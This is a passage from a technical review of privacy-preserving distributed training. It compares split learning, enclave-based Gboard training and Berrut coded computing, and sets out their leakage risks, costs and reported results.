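The same experiment shows how much work can remain for an owner who has delegated everything:

| How the owner takes part | Processor time | Peak memory | Data sent |
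|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on its own device | 8.2 ms | 7.6 MiB | 0.009 MiB |
| Sends readable records to the worker | 4.0 ms | 7.6 MiB | 0.021 MiB |
| Sends encrypted records, with errors kept encrypted | 27.8 ms | 87.7 MiB | 16.3 MiB |

Compared with training locally, sending readable records halved the owner's processor time. Sending encrypted records more than tripled it and used nearly 12 times the memory and about 1,800 times the network traffic, so the owner would have been better off training the model itself.

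This model had only 13 parameters, though, so training it took almost no resources. The reason to delegate is to train larger models. Alkharsh and colleagues found that a network with 2.7 million parameters could train within 256 MiB of memory but not within 64 MiB, and that one with 10.6 million couldn't train within 256 MiB. They didn't measure encrypted delegation for networks of that size, but a device with 64 MiB would have been too small even for the encrypted version of the 13-parameter model, as they ran it. So their experiments include no case where protected delegation lets a device take part that otherwise couldn't.

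### Split learning

Most of the partly delegated systems use some form of split learning, in which the owner runs some layers of the network and a server runs the rest. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar.

Suppose a very small network predicts rent by multiplying the number of rooms by 0.5 and the result by 3. The owner holds the first parameter and the server the second. For a four-room flat at 900 euros, which is 9 in hundreds, one training step goes as follows:

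1. The owner computes 0.5 × 4 = 2 and sends the server this activation and the true rent, 9.
2. The server computes the prediction, 3 × 2 = 6, and the error, 6 − 9 = −3.
3. The server works out the gradient for its own parameter, 2 × (−3) = −6. It also works out the gradient for the activation, 3 × (−3) = −9, and sends that back.
4. The owner works out the gradient for its parameter, 4 × (−9) = −36.

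Both then adjust their own parameters. The server never receives the number of rooms, and neither party needs the other's parameter. In a real network, the last layer on the owner's side is called the cut layer, and each activation is a long list of numbers.

This plain version gives the server the labels, which in medicine may be the diagnoses. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a U-shaped version, in which the owner runs the first and last layers and the server runs only those in between. Suppose the owner multiplies the server's output by a third parameter, 1. The server now sends its 6 to the owner, who multiplies it by 1, finds the error of −3 and returns the gradient 1 × (−3) = −3. The server sees the activations and their gradients, but never the inputs, the labels or the final loss (*LightSplit*, 2026).

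Vepakomma and colleagues also showed how to use split learning when owners have different information about the same patients. For example, a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory each run their own first layers, and the server joins the two sets of activations and runs the remaining layers.

Split learning requires much less computing from each data owner than federated learning does. In an early comparison that Vepakomma and colleagues cite, 100 owners trained an image network together. Each needed 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations with split learning and 29.4 trillion with federated learning, about 190 times as many. Which method needed less traffic depended on the number of owners. For a different network, each of 100 owners transferred 6 gigabytes with split learning and 3 with federated learning. With 500 owners, each transferred 1.2 gigabytes with split learning and 2.4 with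 federated learning. In split learning, every record's activation crosses the network, so when five times as many owners share the same records, each has a fifth of the traffic. In federated learning, traffic depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of rounds.

A federated update mixes many records, but in split learning the server gets a separate activation and gradient for every record. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues warned in their 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that these values can reveal the underlying data. They described one countermeasure, NoPeek, which trains the owner's layers to produce activations less correlated with the input, but they considered formal privacy guarantees for split learning an open problem.

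### Labels kept at home

The rent example shows how a label can leak even from the U-shaped version. The server sent 6 and received −3. If it guesses that the owner's last parameter is 1, it can compute 6 − (−3) = 9, which is the rent.

A classifier leaks its labels in a similar way, because only the correct class's score has a negative gradient. In an untrained model with three classes, the gradients for the scores are roughly (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) if the first class is correct and (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) if the second is. The owner's last layer mixes these numbers before the server sees them, but it mixes them in the same way for every record in a batch, so records with the same label produce similar gradients.

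The other experiment by Alkharsh and colleagues measured this leak. A four-layer network learned to recognise the 12 activities from 36 motion measurements. The owner kept the labels and the first and last layers. The attacker had a small set of other records whose activities it knew, and used them to train a simple classifier on the gradients that the worker receives.

This classifier identified the owner's activities with a balanced accuracy of 0.917, where guessing would give 0.083. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each activity, so common activities don't count for more.) The network the owner was training reached only 0.405 on new records. The worker could identify the wearer's activities far more accurately than the finished model because the gradients depend on the true answers, which the model has to predict.

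The attack scored the same whether the owner sent the labels to the server or kept them. Moving one more layer to the owner's device didn't help either. The attack then scored 0.944, or 0.991 when the attacker combined gradients from three rounds. The move did reduce the owner's traffic by about a third, because the activations at the new cut were smaller.

The experiment used a small network, ten rounds of training and one dataset, so 0.917 isn't a general estimate. But the attack was about as simple as such attacks get, and a better one could recover more. The U-shaped version keeps the server from reading labels directly, but an owner whose labels are diagnoses shouldn't rely on it to keep them secret.

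### Checking the worker's work

Alkharsh and colleagues also added authentication to the U-shaped version. The worker attached a code to each message, computed from the message, the round, the state of the model and a secret key shared with the owner. The owner could recompute the code and reject any message that didn't match.

The owner rejected all 24 messages that an attacker without the key had altered, replayed or sent in the wrong context. But it accepted all 180 messages from tests in which the worker did only part of the computation, reused old results, reversed the sign of the gradients or replaced them with something else. The worker had the key, so it could attach a valid code to any message.

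A worker that charges by the round could have a commercial reason to reuse old results, since doing so cut its computing time by a median of 56 per cent. The owner sent 2.19 MiB under this arrangement, compared with 0.60 MiB for local training, and each round took 1.34 seconds instead of 0.87. Most of the extra time came from splitting the network, since authentication added only about 0.06 seconds.

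Data owners can check a worker's computation in a few ways. They can give the same task to two workers and compare the answers, which works if at least one worker is honest and the training involves no uncontrolled randomness. This approach doubles the computation and shows the data to another party. A trusted execution environment can prove which program ran. A cryptographic proof can show that a result follows from the right inputs, but only for the relation it covers. In VerifyVFL, one of the audited systems, owners can verify that a worker computed a gradient correctly, but the proof isn't tied to a particular round. Alkharsh and colleagues therefore didn't credit it with protection against a worker that sends an old result with a valid proof.

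### One owner and a chain of trainers

Split learning can also help a single owner who wants to use strangers' computers. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, present a system called CliCooper, in which one owner has the data and several workers, called trainers, each hold a segment of the network. By ownership it belongs in the centralised-data setting, but the workers never receive the raw records. It works like this:

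1. The owner replaces each true label with one of several made-up ones. Ten classes might become 20 numbered pseudo-labels, and only the owner knows which belong together.
2. The owner runs its records through a small pre-trained network, limits the size of the activations and adds noise for differential privacy.
3. It sends the noisy activations to the first trainer and the pseudo-labels to the last one. After that, it takes no further part in the training.
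4. The trainers pass activations down the chain and gradients back up until the model stops improving.
5. Each trainer hides a watermark in its own parameters. It has to derive the watermark from the output of the trainer before it, so it can't prepare one in advance.
6. A verifier tests the model's accuracy, checks the watermarks and decides who gets paid.

The data owner sends its activations only once, so the privacy loss from them doesn't grow with each training round. Because it never receives or returns gradients, it also doesn't need to stay online.

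The noise made pictures much harder to reconstruct. Small colour photographs reconstructed from unprotected activations scored 0.50 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With noise, the score fell to 0.38 at ε = 10, 0.22 at ε = 5 and 0.03 at ε = 2. The strongest noise reduced the model's accuracy by up to three percentage points, while weaker noise made little difference.

Hiding the labels was less successful. In a clustering attack, a trainer looks for similar activations to try to work out which pseudo-labels stand for the same true class. CliCooper reduced the success of this attack to 0 per cent on two sets of colour photographs, and Deng and colleagues give this figure in their summary without limiting it to the photographs. The attack still recovered up to 60 per cent of the classes exactly for handwritten digits and up to 92 per cent for news articles. With one clustering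 method, the figure for news articles was 92 per cent even under the strongest noise. An owner of text data should therefore assume that the trainers can see how many kinds of document there are and which ones belong together.

The pseudo-labels also protect the finished model, because outsiders who query it get only meaningless numbers. Deng and colleagues tested an attacker who assigned these numbers to real classes at random and trained a copy on the answers. The copy did little better than guessing. But an attacker could submit a few pictures they recognise and note which numbers come back, so the result probably overstates the protection against anyone who thinks of this.

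With twice as many pseudo-labels as true labels, training took 35 to 77 per cent longer, because the owner must generate extra records to fill the new classes. The watermarks added only milliseconds. They link each trainer to its segment but are weak evidence of how much training it did. A trainer that did very little until the last step might still pass if the other segments made up for it.

CliCooper also depends on a fully trusted verifier, which receives every segment and the owner's part of the network. The owner can be the verifier, so that it doesn't have to trust anyone else with its data, but the trainers then have to trust the owner with their segments and with the decision about their pay.

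### Encrypted upload

Google has moved a much larger system in the same direction. Gboard's phones used to compute their own updates. In the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues described in September 2026, they upload encrypted training data, and trusted execution environments, or enclaves, in Google's data centres do the training:

1. An engineer writes the training program. Google publishes an access policy in a public log, which contains the full text of the program and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
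2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in enclaves. It checks that the log contains both the service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. It has nothing more to do.
4. When training begins, the key service gives decryption keys only to enclaves that are running the listed software.
5. A root enclave runs the program and shares out the work among other enclaves, after checking their software too.
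6. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result to the engineers.

The key service also tracks what a program has already released. Suppose a program publishes a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A new enclave may resume after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not after an earlier one. Otherwise an operator could cause crashes, collect several versions of the same model with different random noise, and average the noise away.

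Engineers can keep settings, or a method of preparing each user's data, secret by loading them while the program is running. Outsiders can't read these, but they can see how the published program uses them and check that the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them.

A program that trains on stored uploads no longer has to wait for phones to be charging, idle and on Wi-Fi at the right moment. For a Japanese language model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each in 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

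This also reduces the noise that differential privacy requires, because hiding a person takes less noise when their data enters the training fewer times and at longer intervals. Over 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each, or 19.5 million in total, each phone's data entered the training 2.3 times on average in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system had used some phones up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. The new one had used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to give the same privacy guarantee.

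Google tested the new English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed as fast with it as with the existing model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The existing model had a privacy loss of 0.641, measured in zCDP, and the new one had 0.215. If δ is one in ten billion, as in Google's earlier figures, these correspond to an ε of at most 8.3 and 4.7. One person's data could then make a result at most about 4,100 times as likely under the old guarantee and about 106 times as likely under the new one, which is still a loose limit.

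The new system hasn't yet led to larger models. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, and argued that moving the work into enclaves could make much larger models possible. Two years later, the largest model Google had trained in the new system had 10 million parameters. Training larger models will probably require enclaves with GPUs and faster communication between them.

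The protection also has gaps. The operator can't read the uploads but can see which ones each round uses. If it couldn't, the same noise would give a stronger guarantee, because an observer would be unsure whether a given person took part in a round. Decryption keys are supposed to expire, for example after 30 days, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Side channels, such as timing or memory access patterns, may also reveal something about the data inside an enclave.

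### Is it still federated learning?

Gboard's current training does not meet the definition of federated learning that Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues gave in 2019. They required that each client's raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and that clients send narrow updates for immediate aggregation. Phones running Gboard now send the training data itself, which may be stored for days before anyone uses it.

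Daly, Eichner and colleagues proposed a different definition in 2024. It still involves many clients and a coordinating service, but it no longer specifies where the data has to be. Instead, a complete system should give clients full control over their data, which programs may use it, and how well those programs anonymise the results. Five of the six people who wrote it had also worked on the 2019 paper. All six worked at Google, which was already designing the kind of system the new definition allows.

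That history is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but the argument is serious. Keeping data local was only ever a means of protecting it, and it doesn't always work. Five law firms that fine-tune a language model and send plain updates satisfy the 2019 definition, even though the master, and sometimes the other firms, may be able to recover sentences from their data. In the old Gboard system, users had to trust that Google's server added the noise. Outsiders can now read the program that adds it, and the enclaves are supposed to guarantee that no other program gets the data.

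The argument for the 2019 definition is that it limits the damage from a breach. Someone who defeats the older system's protections gets updates from the phones in the current rounds and must then reconstruct text from them, whereas someone who defeats the enclaves can directly read the stored training data of millions of people. The 2019 definition is also much easier to understand. People know what it means for their typing to stay on their phone, but very few can judge a key service and an access policy.

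| | Phones train and Google adds the noise | Enclaves train and add the noise |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | Updates | Encrypted training data |
| Who can check the noise | Google | Anyone who can read the published program, provided the enclaves work |
| What users have to trust | Google's phone software and its servers | Google's phone software, AMD's or Intel's chips, and whoever has physical access to them |
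| What a failure exposes | Updates from current rounds | Stored training data |

The chips are the weakest part of the case for the new system. It uses enclaves from AMD and Intel, and the TEE.fail attack worked against both companies' products. Such an attack requires physical access to the machines, which Google has. The enclaves should still stop a curious engineer, a network intruder, or a manager who later wants to use the data for something else. They offer much weaker protection if Google itself decided to attack them. Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known limitations.

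The new system also falls short of parts of the 2024 definition. Daly, Eichner and colleagues wanted users to see a readable summary of each program's purpose, and to choose which programs may use their data or let an organisation they trust choose for them. Gboard instead lets users opt out of training altogether. The phone checks that a policy is in the public log, but Google writes the policy, and the log contains Python code. People outside the company will notice a bad program only if researchers read that code.

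Some designs fall between the two. In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute their own gradients and enclaves only combine them. The raw data stays on the phone, so the system fits the 2019 definition, and the enclaves hide individual updates from Meta. But the phones must still be able to train the model.

The new Gboard system has many data owners, Google's enclaves as workers and a program as master. It is unusual because the program can schedule any upload for any round, as if the data were in an ordinary data centre, yet the company that runs the machines isn't supposed to be able to read any of the data. Calling this federated learning without further explanation would mislead most users, who have heard for years that the term means their data never leaves the phone. Daly, Eichner and colleagues themselves write that saying a system does federated learning has never been enough to describe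 its privacy.

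## What protection costs in each setting: one scheme tested on both

Casella's timings for trusted execution environments and Alkharsh and colleagues' figures for encrypted delegation come from different models and machines, so we can't use them to tell whether protection reduces performance more when one party owns the data or when many do. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the labels DLCD and DLDD, ran one method in both settings with the same models and datasets, which allows a more direct comparison.

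The method is Private Berrut Approximate Coded Computing, or PBACC. It gives each node a point on a curve, as Lagrange coding does. Unlike Lagrange coding, it can also handle ordinary fractions and functions that aren't polynomials, but its answers are approximate.

### Berrut coding without noise

Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2020), in *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing*, designed the original scheme to cope with slow workers, and it had no privacy protection. The owner places K numbers, X₀, X₁ and so on, at positions α₀, α₁ and so on, and draws this curve through them:

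u(z) = [X₀/(z − α₀) − X₁/(z − α₁) + X₂/(z − α₂) − …] / [1/(z − α₀) − 1/(z − α₁) + 1/(z − α₂) − …]

Near α₀, the terms with α₀ outweigh the others, so the curve passes through X₀ at α₀. It passes through each of the other numbers Xᵢ at αᵢ in the same way, where αᵢ = cos((2i + 1)π/2K). Worker j of N, counting from zero, receives the curve's value at βⱼ = cos(jπ/(N − 1)).

Suppose the owner encodes 10 and 20 for three workers. The 10 is at 0.707 and the 20 at −0.707, and the workers' positions are 1, 0 and −1. The first worker's share is

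(10/0.293 − 20/1.707) / (1/0.293 − 1/1.707) = 7.93

The other two receive 15 and 22.07. Each worker applies the required function to its share and returns the result. The owner then uses the same formula to draw a curve through the workers' results at the workers' positions, and reads its height at 0.707 and −0.707.

If the workers return their shares unchanged, the owner should get 10 and 20 back, but it gets 8.33 and 21.67 because three workers are too few for an accurate answer. With four workers, at 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the owner happens to get exactly 10 and 20 in this example. If the third worker never answers, the owner can still decode the other three results, and gets 9.08 and 21.93.

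Four workers can also handle a function with a sharp corner, which Lagrange coding cannot. Suppose each worker returns the amount by which its share exceeds 15, or 0 if it doesn't. The correct answers are 0 and 5, and decoding gives 0.15 and 5.15.

Adding a fifth worker would make the lack of privacy obvious. The positions would be 1, 0.707, 0, −0.707 and −1, so the second and fourth workers would receive the 10 and the 20 themselves.

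### Adding random numbers

PBACC puts T random numbers on the curve alongside the K data values. It draws the random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√T and places them at b + cos((2j + 1)π/2T), where b shifts them away from the data.

For example, the owner might hide a single 10, which goes at z = 0, with one random number, −26, at z = 2. With only two numbers the curve is a straight line, and four workers receive these shares:

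| Worker's position | Share | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 1/2 of the secret and 1/2 of the random number |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/4 of the secret and 1/4 of the random number |
| −0.5 | 19 | 5/4 of the secret minus 1/4 of the random number |
| −1 | 28 | 3/2 of the secret minus 1/2 of the random number |

To decode at z = 0, the owner multiplies the four results by −1/2, 1, 1 and −1/2 and adds them. With unchanged shares, the sum is 4 + 1 + 19 − 14 = 10, so the random number cancels out.

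It doesn't cancel if the workers compute something more complicated, such as the square of their shares, where decoding gives −62 instead of 100. With a smaller random number, 4, the shares would be 7, 8.5, 11.5 and 13, and the decoded square would be 95.5. A large random number hides the secret better but makes the curve steeper, so a few points describe the result less well. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026) proves a similar result for a related scheme with a different decoder. Its upper bound on the decoding error is lower for smoother encoding curves and smoother functions.

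### Leakage in bits

The leakage measure is mutual information, the number of bits a group of colluding nodes can learn about the data from their shares. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information if both answers were equally likely. The calculation treats the encoding as a noisy radio link, with the real numbers as transmitters and the colluding nodes as receivers, and uses the known limit on how much information such a link can carry.

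For one worker and one secret no larger than s, the limit is

log₂(1 + (s²T/σ²) × (weight of the secret / weight of the random number)²)

In the example, T is 1. If s is 10 and σ is 30, the worker at position 1 can learn at most log₂(1 + 1/9) = 0.15 bits. The worker at 0.5 can learn up to 1 bit, because its share contains three times as much of the secret as of the random number. The worker at −0.5 can learn up to 1.9 bits. The stated leakage has to be the most that any worker can learn.

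For a group of c colluders, the limit takes the form

log₂ det(I + (s²T/σ²)(RRᵀ)⁻¹QQᵀ)

Q and R are tables with one row per colluder. Each row of Q lists the weights of the K real numbers in that colluder's share, and each row of R lists the weights of the T random ones. The stated leakage is the largest value for any group of c nodes, divided by K.

As in Lagrange coding, colluders can recover the secret exactly if they outnumber the random numbers, and the limit on leakage is then infinite. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) therefore uses t random matrices against t colluders in a version of Lagrange coding for ordinary numbers. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues used 30 random numbers and limited how much could leak to any 10 of the 50 nodes.

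When K is 1, the secret is at position z = 0. If the number of nodes is odd, the middle node is also at 0 and receives the secret itself. The experiments avoided this because they used 50, 30 and 70 nodes, but a setup with 51 nodes would have no protection against the middle node.

The limit on leakage is also easy to misread as far safer than it is, because the paper's abstract gives it as less than one bit "per participant", while the results section gives it per data element. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a limit of 0.7 bits per pixel allows up to 549 bits per picture. Pixels in such pictures are mostly either black or white, so one bit per pixel would be enough to draw a recognisable digit. The limit is for the worst case, and real shares may reveal much less.

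The limit also covers only one encoding. A central owner encodes its dataset once, but separate owners encode their updated models in every round, so their total allowance over 12 rounds is 12 times the limit.

### Three protected ways to train

The experiment compared ordinary training in each setting with three protected versions, which makes five configurations.

Protected training on centralised data starts with the owner dividing its records into batches of K and encoding each batch. From 60,000 pictures and a K of 10, every worker receives 6,000 coded pictures, each a mixture of ten real ones and the random numbers. Then, for each batch:

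1. The master sends the workers the current model.
2. Each worker runs the model on its coded picture and returns the output.
3. The master decodes the ten real outputs, compares them with the true labels, computes the gradient and updates the model.

The workers can't compute the gradient themselves because the loss merges the ten outputs into one number, which the master could no longer decode. The owner could instead encode everything at a single point and let the workers do all the training, but each worker would have to process as many pictures as the entire dataset contains. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues described this version but didn't test it.

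In the tested version, the master seems to save very little work. The gradient for a network's early layers depends on what every layer produced for the real pictures, but the workers return only the final outputs. To get the other layers' outputs, the master would apparently have to run the network on its own records, which would also produce the final outputs that the workers return.

Protected aggregation on decentralised data does not change local training. After training, each owner encodes its local model and sends one share to every other node. Each node combines the shares it receives and sends the result to the master, which decodes the global model. Secure aggregation with masks gives the master only a sum, while here the nodes can combine the models in other ways, such as by taking a median.

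Protected training on decentralised data hides the model instead. The master encodes the global model into shares and sends one to each owner. Each share is a distorted model with the same size and structure as the real one. The owner trains it on its own records and returns it, and the master decodes all the returned models together.

Martínez-Luaña and colleagues summarise the exposure as follows:

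| Configuration | Who else sees the records | Who else sees the local models | Who else sees the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised data, plain | The nodes | The master | The nodes |
| Centralised data, protected training | Nobody | Nobody | The nodes |
| Decentralised data, plain | Nobody | The master | The nodes |
| Decentralised data, protected aggregation | Nobody | Nobody | The nodes |
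| Decentralised data, protected training | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

They call the last configuration the most secure, which is doubtful. It may hide the model from the owners, but it doesn't hide their updates from the master, which made the shares and knows exactly which distorted model each owner started from. Suppose the master in the rent example sends landlord A a share of 1.7 instead of the true θ of 1, and A returns 1.825 after one step. The master can compute A's gradient at 1.7 as (1.7 − 1.825)/0.1 = −1.25 and use it for gradient inversion, just as in ordinary federated learning.

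The row for protected training on centralised data also omits a possible leak through the model updates. The workers receive a new model after every batch, and the difference between two consecutive models gives them the gradient for ten pictures. Small batches and single steps favoured gradient inversion in Du and colleagues' tests, so one worker could try to reconstruct the records without using its shares. The leakage limit doesn't cover this attack, and nobody has published a test of it on PBACC.

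Protected aggregation keeps individual models more private. The master never receives them, and the nodes receive only shares of each other's models. The global model is still exposed, as it is with masks.

### The cost for an image classifier

In the main test, 50 nodes trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The limit on leakage was 0.7 bits for centralised data and 0.6 for decentralised data.

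| Configuration | Accuracy | Rounds | Sharing, per round | Computing, per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised data, plain | 0.98 | 11.8 | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 84 s |
| Centralised data, protected training | 0.98 | 1 | 6,450 s | 269 s | 6,831 s |
| Decentralised data, plain | 0.98 | 12.2 | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 81 s |
| Decentralised data, protected aggregation | 0.98 | 13.6 | 38.8 s | 3.5 s | 743 s |
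| Decentralised data, protected training | 0.86 | 47.1 | 29.3 s | 7.3 s | 1,724 s |

The published table lists 13.6 rounds for plain training on decentralised data and 12.2 for protected aggregation. These numbers must have been swapped, because the total times only work out the other way round and the paper's separate table on noise levels lists 13.6 for protected aggregation. Protection therefore slightly slowed convergence, from 12.2 rounds to 13.6.

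Without protection, the two settings took almost the same time. Protection multiplied the total time by 81 for centralised data and by 9 for aggregation on decentralised data. Nearly all of the increase for centralised data came from sending the model out again for every batch. With 6,000 batches and 50 workers, one pass through the data takes 300,000 messages containing a model and another 300,000 containing outputs. Training without protection takes 100 model-sized messages per round.

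Protected aggregation needs 2,550 model-sized messages per round, because every owner sends a share to each of the other 49. Encoding also takes the owners 12 seconds per round. Secure aggregation with masks avoids sending whole models between owners, but Martínez-Luaña and colleagues didn't run it for comparison.

Only protected training on decentralised data lost accuracy. Its decoding formula weights the trained models very unequally, which doesn't support Martínez-Luaña and colleagues' expectation that the decoded model will be similar to an average of them all. With 50 nodes and the secret at z = 0, the two middle nodes get a weight of 0.62 each, the next two get −0.21 each, and the weights keep changing sign and shrinking. A plain average would give every node 0.02. The unequal weights don't matter if all the results lie on one smooth curve, which is roughly true in the other configurations.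 But here each owner trains on different records, so two owners largely determine the global model, and some owners' models are subtracted from it. That probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

### An autoencoder and a survival model

The other two tests used a variational autoencoder, which learned to compress and recreate pictures of clothing, and a Cox regression, which predicted breast cancer patients' survival from their gene data. A lower test loss is better.

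| Configuration | Autoencoder, 30 nodes: test loss | Autoencoder: total time | Survival model, 70 nodes: total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised data, plain | 290 | 1,430 s | 62 s |
| Centralised data, protected training | 290 | 129,675 s | 38 s |
| Decentralised data, plain | 290 | 1,544 s | 62 s |
| Decentralised data, protected aggregation | 290 | 6,476 s | 598 s |
| Decentralised data, protected training | 461 | 327 s | 105 s |

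Protection increased the autoencoder's training time on centralised data from 24 minutes to 36 hours. Protected training on decentralised data looks fast only because the model stopped improving after 2.6 rounds, at a much worse loss. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues had to use an unusual type of autoencoder because the distorted parameters made the ordinary type compute exponentials too large for the computer to store. So the scheme works with some functions that aren't polynomials, but in practice not with all of them.

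The survival model is much smaller, and for this model protected training on centralised data took less time than plain training. Protected training needed only a single pass, whereas plain training needed ten rounds. Sending a tiny model many times also takes little time, because the size of the model in each message matters much more than the number of messages.

All five configurations reached a test loss of 0.0 on the survival data. That is surprisingly good for predicting how long real patients survive, so this test is a weak check on whether protection reduces quality.

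### More noise

Martínez-Luaña and colleagues then raised σ from 10 to 400. For the digit classifier, the accuracy was:

| σ | Centralised data, protected training | Decentralised data, protected aggregation | Decentralised data, protected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

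Guessing among ten digits would give an accuracy of 0.10. The centralised version tolerates noise far better. The paper attributes this to the ten well-spaced data positions and to all the workers evaluating the same function. The master also does the rest of the training itself, on exact labels, so noise can enter only through the decoded outputs.

Each row of this table compares the versions at the same noise level, which doesn't give them the same privacy. With ten real numbers on the curve instead of one, the centralised version needed a σ of 30 to reduce leakage to 0.7 bits, while the others reached 0.6 bits with a σ of 10.

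On the autoencoder, the centralised version's loss rose only from 290 to 294 over the same range. With protected aggregation, the loss rose from 290 to 736 at a σ of 100 and to 8,980 at 400. The paper's text reports no loss of utility for protected aggregation in this test, but its own figures contradict that. For the survival model, the loss stayed very close to zero with protected aggregation but reached 5.5 with protected training on decentralised data.

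The text and the table of settings also give different learning rates for the digit classifier. According to the text, protected training on centralised data worked better with a rate of 0.025, but the table lists 0.001 for all five configurations. The text probably names the wrong configuration, because its explanation, about models merging during decoding, fits protected training on decentralised data, and the autoencoder's settings list 0.025 for that configuration. Anyone trying to reproduce the accuracy of 0.86 would need to know which rate produced it.

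### How far the comparison holds

All the nodes ran on one computer with a single graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090, and exchanged messages through web requests on that machine. Fifty real workers wouldn't share one card, so their computing would be faster than in this test. But messages between real sites take longer to arrive, and the centralised version needs 6,000 exchanges one after another. An extra 50 milliseconds per exchange would add five minutes to one pass, not counting the time to send the models over a slower connection.

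The number of rounds isn't comparable either. In a plain round, each node takes 120 training steps on its own 1,200 pictures, and then the master averages the results once. In the protected centralised version, a round is 6,000 consecutive updates of a single model on the whole dataset. Finishing in one round therefore doesn't show that the protected version trains efficiently, and total time is a better measure.

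In the decentralised tests, every owner had an equal part of the dataset, but real owners have different amounts and kinds of data. Protected aggregation would probably work about as well as ordinary federated learning on such data, since the local training is the same. Protected training could do much worse, because its global model depends heavily on two owners. If those two were a children's hospital and a small rural clinic, the model would mostly reflect their patients.

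In the 2025 paper, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues also measured protection only by calculation and reported no attacks on the trained models. They suggested that protected training on decentralised data also provides some output privacy, but acknowledged that membership inference would be needed to confirm this.

### Attacks and false results

A year later, the group ran such attacks in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026), which tested protected aggregation with many owners and protected training with one owner. It did not test protected training with many owners, so the 2025 paper is still the only source for the accuracy of 0.86 and the claim of greatest security. The group also uses "decentralized learning" for the one-owner setting, which gives "decentralized" another meaning.

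In the setting with many owners, membership inference was measured by its AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random training record as more likely to be a member than a random outside record (0.5 for guessing).

| Protection | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.620 |
| Berrut coding | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0.503 | 0.502 |
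| Differential privacy | 0.502 | 0.501 |

The attack wasn't the same in each row. Without protection, a malicious master kept sending one owner's update back to that owner instead of the average, so the victim's model overfitted its own records. With Berrut coding, the master can't single out one owner's update, so the attack had to use the global model. The results show that the coding blocks the first attack, but not that it makes the global model any safer, because the table has no figure for an attack on an unprotected global model.

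After ten rounds on the digits, accuracy was 0.985 with Berrut coding, with homomorphic encryption and with no protection, but only 0.50 with the differential-privacy method. The usual argument for coded computing over encryption is that it takes less computation, but this comparison doesn't test that because none of the tables includes running times.

Berrut coding did have an advantage when some owners sent updates full of random noise, because it let the nodes use rules other than plain averaging. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 0.63 without protection, 0.59 with Berrut coding and 0.62 with the encryption scheme, which supported only averaging. With Berrut coding, accuracy was 0.976 when the nodes computed a median on the shares instead, and 0.983 when they used multi-Krum, a rule that averages only the updates most similar to their neighbours. Berrut coding therefore partly solves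 the problem that hidden updates make sabotage hard to detect. The figures for differential privacy under this attack are identical to those without an attack, so they can't be used as evidence.

With one owner, the danger is workers who return false outputs. The master decodes the results of several overlapping groups of workers and compares the answers. Honest groups differ slightly because decoding is approximate, so the master first runs a small sample itself to learn how large a difference to expect. It then works out which workers appear in the groups that fail this comparison, drops them and decodes again. After five rounds with noisy workers, accuracy was 0.978 with these checks and 0.633 without protection. Analog Lagrange coding, a version for ordinary numbers, reached 0.974, but only after the researchers replaced the network's activation functions with polynomials.

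Martínez-Luaña and colleagues also estimated how much information the encoded records reveal about the originals. Their estimate was 1.012 bits, close to the theoretical upper limit of 1 bit, which they take as support for their assumptions. The small excess can result from statistical error, but the estimate also means that the leakage from real data was close to the formula's worst case.

Other researchers have kept some parts of the scheme and replaced others. *On Securing Berrut Approximated Coded Computing Through Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2025) focuses on workers that return wrong answers and does not address privacy. *Basis-Spline Assisted Coded Computing* (2026) replaces Berrut's formula with splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces.

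*Basis Selection For Analog Coded Computing Under Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses differential privacy instead of bits to measure what colluding workers learn. This makes its guarantee easier to compare with those for noisy gradients, but only if both protect the same thing. In this analysis, two datasets count as neighbours if they differ in a single number. A patient's record usually contains many numbers, so hiding the whole record would take more noise than hiding one blood pressure reading.
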